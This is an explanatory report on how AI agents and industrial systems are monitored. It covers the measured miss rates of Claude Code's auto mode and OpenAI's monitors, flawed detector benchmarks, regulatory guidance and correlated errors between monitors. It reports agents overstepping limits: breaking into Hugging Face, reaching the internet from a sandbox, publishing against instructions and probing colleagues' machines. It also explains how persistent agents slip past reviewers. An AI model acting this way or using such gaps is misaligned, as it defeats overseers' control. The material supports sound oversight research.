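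A *process detector* monitors the plant's readings instead of its messages. For example, when a pump speeds up, the flow through the pipe should rise. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) describes the usual steps: the detector learns which readings to expect, compares them with what the sensors report, and converts the difference into a score, which triggers an alarm if it is high enough.

Many process detectors use *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how readings rise and fall together. The detector rebuilds each new set of readings from those patterns alone, and a large difference between the rebuilt and actual readings suggests something is wrong. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, traces the method's use in process plants to the early 1990s.

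A *safety system* is separate from the ordinary controls, with its own sensors and a few fixed limits. If the pressure in a boiler passes the limit, the system shuts the boiler down, regardless of whether a worn valve, an intruder or an AI agent raised the pressure. This is a big advantage over office monitoring, which usually depends on working out whether somebody meant to allow an action. But a safety system protects only against dangers that its engineers foresaw and could express as a limit.

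### Regular traffic, poor records

Anomaly detection suits a plant better than an office. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) gives three reasons: normal behaviour in a plant is repetitive, its readings move together, and examples of normal operation are easier to collect than examples of attacks. A filter pump does the same work every day and physics limits what its readings can be, while an office agent's tasks may change daily. A plant is therefore close to the narrow target that Sommer and Paxson recommended.

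Connecting an agent could reduce that advantage. Suppose an agent adjusts setpoints whenever it can save electricity. Its commands will be irregular, and the network sensor will either raise an alert each time or learn to treat irregular commands as normal.

Plants are also harder to monitor because it can be difficult to establish who issued a command. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common in industry, carries commands without any proof of who sent them. A network sensor can record that a command came from the engineering computer's address, but not whether an engineer, an agent or an intruder sent it. Older controllers may also keep few records, so an investigator might know that a setpoint changed at 02:10 but not be able to find out who changed it.

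False alarms also do more harm in these systems. In an office, a false alarm mostly wastes an analyst's time. If a detector can shut down a turbine on its own, a false alarm stops production, and restarting heavy machinery is risky. CISA warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents and can distract operators into making errors. This is a good reason to let a detector alert a person but not act, although a person takes longer to respond.

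### Two permitted changes at a water plant

Consider an invented water plant that disinfects with chlorine. Disinfection depends on both the amount of chlorine and how long it stays in contact with the water. Engineers multiply the concentration, in milligrams per litre, by the contact time in minutes. At this plant the result must be at least 60. (Real plants also allow for temperature, acidity and how well the water mixes.)

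The water flows at 500 cubic metres an hour through a tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres. Operators may set the chlorine from 0.8 to 2.0 milligrams per litre and the tank level from 50% to 100%. They normally keep the chlorine at 1.2 milligrams per litre and the tank at 90%.

The plant has assigned an AI agent to reduce chemical costs. One evening, the agent lowers the chlorine setpoint to 0.8. It doesn't know that an operator lowered the tank level to 50% an hour earlier to prepare for maintenance.

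| Chlorine (mg per litre) | Tank level | Contact time (minutes) | Chlorine × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90% | 108 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 108 | 86 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 60 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 60 | 48 |

Either change alone would have been safe. Together they leave the water under-disinfected, although every setting is within its permitted range.

The network sensor detects an authorised computer sending a familiar kind of command. The limit alarms do not sound because neither value has crossed a limit. A safety system that trips when chlorine falls below 0.5 does not trip either.

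The process detector might catch it, depending on the method. If chlorine and tank level normally vary independently, low values of both don't break any pattern between them, so PCA could easily miss it. A detector that measures how far today's readings are from the closest readings in its records would have a better chance, if the plant has rarely run in this state before.

An alarm on the product of chlorine and time would solve the problem. Water engineers know this quantity well, so a real plant would probably calculate it. Combinations that nobody has thought of are harder to catch. A plant with 50 adjustable settings has 1,225 possible pairs, most of them harmless, so engineers have to work out which ones need an alarm.

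Blakely tested detectors on similar disturbances. One of them, *operator mimicry*, consists of small, infrequent setpoint changes that an operator could plausibly have made. In the milder versions of every disturbance, the values stay within the plant's permitted range, so they don't trigger a simple limit alarm.

### How a random guess scored 0.96

Researchers often test process detectors on data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant built for experiments. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset as readings from 51 sensors over 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers injected 41 anomalies during the last four, using various attack methods. A detector learns from the normal days and then has to find the attacks.

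Researchers have reported F1 scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, for detectors tested on data like this. Many of those scores rely on a rule called *point-adjust*, which counts an entire attack as flagged if the detector flags even one moment of it.

The rule reflects the sensible idea that an operator needs only one alarm to start responding, but it rewards correct alarms far more than it penalizes false ones. Suppose a program uses no data from the plant and flags 1% of all seconds at random. The probability that it flags at least one of the 600 seconds in a ten-minute attack is 1 − 0.99<sup>600</sup>, or 99.8%. Point-adjust then counts all 600 seconds as detected, while each false alarm outside an attack counts as only one second. If attacks take up 12% of the test, which is about right for SWaT, this program gets an F1 score of roughly 0.96.

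Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, scored a random guess alongside seven published methods and several simple ones. These are some of their results on SWaT:

| Method | F1 with point-adjust | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| AnomalyTransformer, a neural network | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| MERLIN, which looks for unusual stretches of data | 0.934 | 0.217 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |
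| GDN, a neural network that maps how sensors relate | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| Flag any reading outside its normal range | 0.234 | 0.231 |

With point-adjust, the random guess beat all seven published methods. Without it, MERLIN scored no better than the guess, and a detector that flagged every moment would also score about 0.218. PCA scored highest, ahead of much more complex neural networks.

The method in the last row checks each reading against its normal range, which is essentially a limit alarm. On SWaT, it did hardly better than guessing. The scores alone don't show whether it missed most of the attacks or flagged nearly every moment as an attack.

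Even the scores without point-adjust are probably too high. Sarfraz and colleagues followed the field's custom of choosing each detector's alarm threshold after seeing the test data, though they say they aren't content with it, and a plant has to choose its threshold before an attack. Sarfraz and colleagues also consider SWaT unreliable and want researchers to stop using it as a benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that some periods labelled as attacks look more like normal operation than like other attacks, which would make a good detector appear worse than it is.

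Point-adjust also doesn't account for detection delay, which is a serious omission in a plant. A detector that raises its only alarm in the last second of an attack scores the same as one that raises it in the first second.

Kim and colleagues propose a stricter version that credits the whole attack only if the detector flags more than a chosen share of it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested this rule and other replacements on six datasets, not including SWaT. None of the replacements gave a random detector a high score on a single try. When Lyu reported the best of several random tries, some replacements readily gave high scores, one after only three tries, but Kim and colleagues' rule held up well. Readers of a detector's score therefore need to know how many versions its makers tried, as well as which rule they used.

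### From a simulator to a real plant

SWaT is a small physical plant, but much of the other evidence comes from simulators. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, reports that Hartung and colleagues compared thirty methods on a simulated chemical process and two working pilot plants. Average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator. Those tests used ordinary faults, so Blakely asked whether the same gap would appear with deliberate attacks.

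He applied the same set of disturbances to two recordings of normal operation, one from a simulated chemical process and the other from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. He then measured how much each of 11 detectors caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal data. This measure is closer to an operator's problem than F1 is, because operators have to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate before they know anything about the attack.

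At the second mildest of four severity levels on the simulator, the older statistical methods caught everything in six of the seven disturbances, and the neural networks caught at least 89% in two. Detection rates fell on the real plant by amounts that varied between detectors, and the neural networks did worst. The detectors ranked in broadly the same order in both places, so an operator may be able to use a simulator to decide which detector to buy, but not to predict how often it will catch an attack on the real plant.

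A false-positive rate of 0.1% can also produce many false alarms if the detector judges the plant often. At that rate, a detector that judges once a second would raise about 86 false alarms a day, although many would probably come in bursts that an operator could treat as single alarms. If it judged once a minute, it would raise one or two a day.

The study could overstate or understate how hard such attacks are to detect. Blakely altered recorded data, so the sodium facility never physically responded to a disturbance, and a real response might have revealed the attack. But nobody designed the disturbances to get past a particular detector, which a determined attacker would try to do. Both processes were also running steadily. Attacks could well be harder to detect on a power grid, where demand changes all day.

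Plants also change. *Where Does Detection Fail?* lists an outdated picture of normal operation among the reasons that detectors miss attacks. This could be a particular problem with an agent whose job is to improve the plant, since it keeps moving the plant away from the state the detector was trained on. Operators can retrain the detector on recent data, but it may learn to classify the agent's mistakes as normal.

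### What the agencies ask of operators

The December 2025 principles tell operators to understand AI, to decide whether they need it in OT at all, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. Within these, CISA and its partners make several demands that bear directly on agents:

- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.
- AI shouldn't actively control equipment without a person involved in the decision.
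- The plant should preferably send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant's network.
- Logs should record the AI under an identity that nobody could confuse with a person or an ordinary machine.
- Operators should define safe limits for devices, and know how the AI's false alarms compare with the rate of real events.
- If the AI fails, the plant should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control.

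The last demand depends on people as much as equipment. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agency suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

Sending data only outwards is probably the strongest of these measures, because it removes the agent's ability to issue commands and doesn't rely on anybody noticing a bad one. But it doesn't protect against bad advice. In the water-plant example, the agent could recommend lower chlorine and a busy operator could agree. Human approval would prevent the harm only if the person approving the change knew about the tank, and limits on individual devices wouldn't help. The operator would need to see both changes together, which is a reason to show the AI's recommendations on the same screen as the state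 of the plant. CISA suggests something similar for monitoring a maintenance system.

CISA (2026) released the second document on 1 May with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). It covers AI agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers back to the December principles for OT. It is still relevant to a utility, because any AI agents there are most likely to be in its offices.

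The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents restricted to low-risk work. They also want the people who design or run a system, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. For monitoring, they recommend baselines of agents' behaviour, alerts when an agent's actions don't match its stated intentions, and several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system logs the agents can't alter.

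This is sensible advice, but neither document specifies how well a monitor has to perform. CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with real events but doesn't give an acceptable ratio. The May guidance sets no minimum detection rate and notes that existing tests of agents' security may miss critical problems. Both documents are advisory, so an operator can ignore them without penalty unless another rule applies.

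### What EU law will require

In the European Union, some of these demands will become legal duties. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must design such a system to record events automatically and make sure that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

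These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts.

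Whether the Act's logging and oversight duties apply to an agent depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. The definition includes components whose failure would endanger people's health or safety, so an agent that sets a chlorine dose would arguably qualify, while one that plans maintenance might not. The Act's introductory notes exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. An AI monitor that looks for intruders in a power company's network could escape those duties, even if the company relies on it to protect systems that are subject to them.

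Six months of logs would have been enough for the Australian cases, which were discovered within about four months. But the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so if a utility installs a controller with built-in AI in 2027, it could run for a long time without having to meet these requirements.

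## How does one AI system monitor another, and how much does it catch?

When the purchasing clerk's agent emailed a foam supplier its rivals' prices, it used only permissions the clerk had. The email was wrong only because it didn't fit what she had asked for, and requests like hers rarely reach the tools that collect logs. An AI monitor can read the request and judge whether each step fits it. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such monitors and have published some results, though mostly for cases they had staged or already knew about.

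### Monitoring the clerk's agent

The clerk had asked her agent to check an invoice against the order and reply to the supplier. To monitor the agent, a program puts that request and the agent's steps so far into a prompt for a second language model. The prompt also contains written rules, such as a ban on sending confidential information outside the company, and asks for a score from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful). The scores might look like this:

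| Agent's step | Score |
|---|---|
| Opens the invoice | 1 |
| Looks up the order | 1 |
| Opens contracts with other foam suppliers | 30 |
| Writes a note comparing their prices | 45 |
| Prepares an email to the supplier that includes the note | 94 |

Opening the contracts gets a medium score because other suppliers' prices might conceivably help check an invoice. The email gets a high score because the request doesn't require telling a supplier what its rivals charge. If the clerk had asked the agent to tell the supplier which prices to beat, the same email should get a low score.

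The organisation then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor acts. It could run the monitor on 2,000 ordinary tasks and find the score that only ten of them exceed, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Running the monitor on a separate set of harmful tasks then shows its detection rate at that threshold. A lower threshold would catch more harm but interrupt more ordinary work. Where harmful acts are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. When a monitor answers only yes or no, developers adjust how readily it flags tasks by rewording its instructions.

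A monitor can check each action before it happens and block, for example, an email leaking prices to a supplier. It can also read the record afterwards, which lets it judge the whole trajectory without delaying the agent, but by then the supplier already has the prices. A third option is to follow a task as it unfolds and pause it when the steps so far start to look wrong.

Developers also have to decide how much the monitor reads. The agent's tool calls show what it is doing. Tool outputs, such as the text of the invoice, may reveal a planted instruction, and the chain of thought may reveal the agent's aim, as it did when METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. But tool outputs can contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead the monitor, and the agent's justification for an action may also persuade the monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices about what their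 monitors read.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, an AI monitor makes most of these decisions instead.

Many actions skip the monitor. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside its project, partly because a developer can review and undo the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor an attacker could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. It also found that including them made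 the monitor worse at catching unauthorised actions. A separate check scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

The monitor first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers "block", the same model looks at the case again, reasoning in writing before it decides. The agent then receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

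The instructions treat anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), and the agent started deleting copies on a shared server. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. Either deletion could have been legitimate if the user had been more specific, so a rule that checks only the agent's command can't determine whether it was authorised.

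### How much auto mode misses

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The monitor's quick first answer would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and a second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also increased the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real ones.

Several later tests used other kinds of harmful cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two, one with paid testers and one by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much worse results.

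| Test | Harmful cases | How the testers obtained them | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 52 | Staff sessions in which someone refused the action or flagged it later | 17% |
| Anthropic, data theft | 1,000 | Generated for the test | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1,053 | Dangerous commands swapped into approval requests | 11% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |
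| Stress test in BestHub | 142 | Actions beyond the agent's authority in 128 staged scenarios | 81% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures because it comes from real behaviour, but it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage, which would make the monitor look better on them than on new ones. The set also can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

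An AI monitor's main advantage over a log rule is that it can judge whether an action fits the user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

This may help explain the stress test results. The scenarios varied how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus judged each action, and people verified its judgements. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions. The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the monitor, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without a check. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached the monitor, it missed 64, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the harmless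 actions it checked, and making it stricter would block more of them. If the scenarios concentrated on unclear permission, they tested the monitor where it is weakest, and the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use. Still, the gap between 17% and 70% is so large that I wouldn't expect any single figure to predict how auto mode performs in a particular company.

People do much worse than auto mode, at least when they have to approve one request after another. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers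 may be more careful with real projects. But real users approve 97% of requests by Anthropic's latest count, which suggests that many aren't reading them closely either.

Willison accepts that this kind of fatigue is real but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

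Anthropic's most striking result is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the safeguards switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the models were resisting nearly all of these attacks without help.

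The same test is more informative about auto-review, a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with auto-review, so auto-review seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the test. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

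### OpenAI's monitor for long tasks

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used internally and that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. In another, it published results on a public website, though its user had told it to post them only on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

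OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm is false.

To test this monitor, OpenAI reran "a small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. OpenAI didn't report the number of cases, the detection rate or the false-positive rate. The model also didn't always misbehave the same way in the reruns, which makes a before-and-after comparison less exact.

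The "low-severity" rating is debatable for some of the misses. In one, the model ran a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine it was using, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to access some that belonged to other employees. These attempts caused little harm, but a monitor should ideally catch such attempts before their outcome is known.

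### Would OpenAI's monitors have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. At the time, it focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work more than on research tests such as ExploitGym. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. In its August report, OpenAI makes two claims about what its other monitors would have done.

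Auto-review checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. OpenAI reports that in "preliminary experiments" auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run it tested. This is plausible, since many of the actions were blatant. But OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, how it chose them, or what percentage of the dangerous actions would have been flagged.

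It also gives no false-positive rate, which matters a great deal because the agents' task in ExploitGym is to attack software. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the agents' answers to the test as unsafe. A reviewer that flagged nearly everything in ExploitGym would catch most of the dangerous actions, but it would also make the test impossible to run.

Even a good reviewer may not stop a persistent agent. Suppose it catches 80% of dangerous actions and misses the rest at random. If it blocks the actions it flags but lets the agent continue, an agent that makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. If the first flag ends the run, the chance falls to 20%. Under a rule like Anthropic's, which stops the agent after three blocks in a row, the chance is 49%. The response to a flag can therefore matter as much as the detection rate.

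OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning would have given the monitor plenty of evidence. In one example quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent described its attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued to consider it.

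However, the agents had regained internet access about 76 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face, so a page "more than a day" ahead could have come as much as 52 hours after they regained access. The claim also covers only the page, not whether responders would have acted on it, and they had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked either claim, and METR's investigation didn't cover the company's safeguards.

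### Why a forward test would be stronger

By August, OpenAI knew what its agents had done and what they had written while doing it. It says it used this knowledge to make its monitor better at finding the same kinds of behaviour in old records. If its current monitor includes those improvements, its success in finding the July activity partly reflects what OpenAI already knew about the incident.

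A replay of one incident also can't show how often the monitor would have sent staff false alarms. If it had sent 30 that week, responders might well have dismissed the real one. About 1,200 agents took part, but they shared a message board and copied each other's methods, so catching all of them is closer to one success than to 1,200.

In a forward test, the developers would freeze the monitor and its threshold before running it on activity they hadn't seen. Someone else would determine what the agents had done, including in sessions the monitor didn't flag, and count the misses and false alarms.

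After Apollo shared some successful attacks on auto mode, Anthropic improved the monitor, and Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The improved monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This is better evidence than a replay because Anthropic couldn't tune the monitor to these attacks, but the attacks were still synthetic.

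### OpenAI's new rules and the alert of 20 September

OpenAI has changed both its monitoring and what happens after an alert. It aims to monitor the chain of thought of every model connected to tools, including during training, testing and internal coding. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

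The expectation to pause is probably the most important change because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In June, responders could leave ExploitGym running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, to keep it running they would have had to show that the alert was false, but the alert was correct. The 30-minute goal is less demanding than it looks because it is measured from when the monitor surfaces the activity, which may be long after the agent acted.

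On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later.

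This case is the closest thing to a forward test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had assumed that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded", as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), and here it did. The response was far too slow if the 30-minute expectation applied. One success can't establish a detection rate, and The Straits Times describes the source of the alert only as an internal monitoring system, so it may not have been an AI monitor.

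### Is it practical to use AI to police AI?

Steve Wilson, chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, argues in Computer Weekly's *Exabeam* (2025) that checking every prompt for bad content can take as much work as answering it. This might double the cost of the system and add several seconds to each prompt. He also thinks planted instructions are hard to recognise, because attackers can write them in any language, in emojis, or inside images and audio.

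Wilson would rather learn how each agent normally behaves and look for changes, and Exabeam sells products that work this way. This is difficult when an agent's work varies, because it has no steady baseline. Wilson doesn't reject AI monitors outright, and he calls AI "absolutely part of the answer".

His cost estimate seems reasonable for a monitor that studies everything, but companies can check much less. Auto mode skips many actions, leaves out tool outputs (often the longest part of the record) and usually needs only a one-word answer from the monitor. Anthropic says the checks add a small number of tokens per tool call, and it has stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for them. Studying long records closely is far more expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. That might be worth paying to investigate a break-in,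 but not to check an expense claim.

The delay a monitor adds depends on when it checks the agent's actions. If it spends three seconds checking each of 50 actions before they run, it adds two and a half minutes to the task. That would annoy somebody waiting for an answer, but it hardly matters for an agent that runs overnight. A person who had to approve the same 50 actions would take longer. A monitor that reads the record afterwards adds no delay but can't prevent the first harmful act.

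A monitor doesn't always have to recognise disguised instructions to block the harmful action they lead to. If an agent reads a web page in Japanese and then tries to send a company's passwords to an unknown address, auto mode's monitor can block the transfer without having read the page. This works less well when the harmful action resembles the agent's task, such as when a mail agent forwards a message.

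The strongest argument for AI monitors is that the alternatives handle scale and context badly. A person would have needed decades to read the records of the July incident, and Anthropic's testers were approving nearly every dangerous command after 50 or more requests. Log rules are fast and cheap to run but don't account for what the user asked for. Hugging Face relied on a language model to sort its alerts when it found the intruders.

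Monitoring also reduces privacy, which Wilson doesn't discuss. To judge whether an action fits the task, a monitor has to read the user's request, and it may also read the documents the agent opened and the agent's reasoning about them. For the expense agent, that could include card numbers and where an employee stayed. If the company that supplies the agent's model also runs the monitor, it has already received this text, but using another supplier's monitor means sending it to one more company.

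A monitor that blocks actions on the spot could discard the text it reads as soon as it has decided, but one that reports afterwards has to keep the text, and someone has to read at least the flagged parts to check whether the alert is right. Auto mode's monitor doesn't receive tool outputs, which keeps many documents away from it. Anthropic left them out for security, though, and its separate check for planted instructions still scans them. To measure how much its monitor misses, an organisation also has to let someone read sessions that raised no alert. For its own study of real sessions, Anthropic used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data.

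## Do AI monitors miss the same things as the systems they watch?

Anthropic's auto mode uses a Claude model to check a Claude agent. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July break-in, to read the records of the incident. A monitor adds little if it misjudges the same cases as the agent it checks, or misses whatever another monitor has already missed. Two systems have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

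### Two monitors that each miss 5%

The company in the earlier example runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones. If it adds a second monitor with the same detection rate, and an alert from either one stops the session, a harmful session gets through only when both monitors miss it.

If each monitor misses a share *q* of harmful sessions, the share that both miss is

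*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At 0, the misses are independent and only *q*² remains. At 1, the monitors always miss the same sessions. With *q* at 5%, the results are:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Share that both miss | Missed sessions a year, of 3,650 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | 44 |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 78 |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 148 |
| 1 | 5% | 183 |

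When two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.4, they miss the same session nearly nine times as often as they would with independent errors. If one monitor misses a session, the other also misses it 43% of the time instead of 5%.

The second monitor is still worth having because it more than halves the misses. But a company that assumed the monitors' errors were independent would expect to miss nine sessions a year and would actually miss 78. Improving the monitors would also help less than the company expected. If both monitors halved their miss rates to 2.5%, shared misses would fall by three quarters if the errors were independent, but only by about half, to 1.04%, at a correlation of 0.4.

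The same formula applies to false alarms. At a correlation of 0.4, a second check would leave about 4,000 of the company's 10,000 daily false alarms instead of 100.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs for the same job, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

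Twenty-seven students at one university in Virginia and one in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

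The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same case. That is about ten times the 126 or so cases that the published statistics imply for independent errors. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed in all of those cases. Chance alone would predict less than one shared failure between them.

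Several students had misunderstood the same things. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. At least two forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment.

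One suggested explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Differences in difficulty alone can produce a sizeable correlation between monitors' errors. Suppose 90% of harmful sessions are easy and a monitor misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it misses 41% of them. Overall, it misses 5%. Two such monitors would both miss 1.69% of harmful sessions even if their errors were independent within each group, which gives a correlation of about 0.3.

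The experiment used short programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and a single problem. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton also found that versions did not fail independently on a different problem, but later showed that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one.

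### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

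Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, but only by about seven percentage points on one set of questions and two on the other. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from a company called Writer, yet the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer would gain almost no variety by using both.

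However, the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they go wrong together and isn't the *ρ* in the formula. A monitor that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" can be wrong in only one way on each case.

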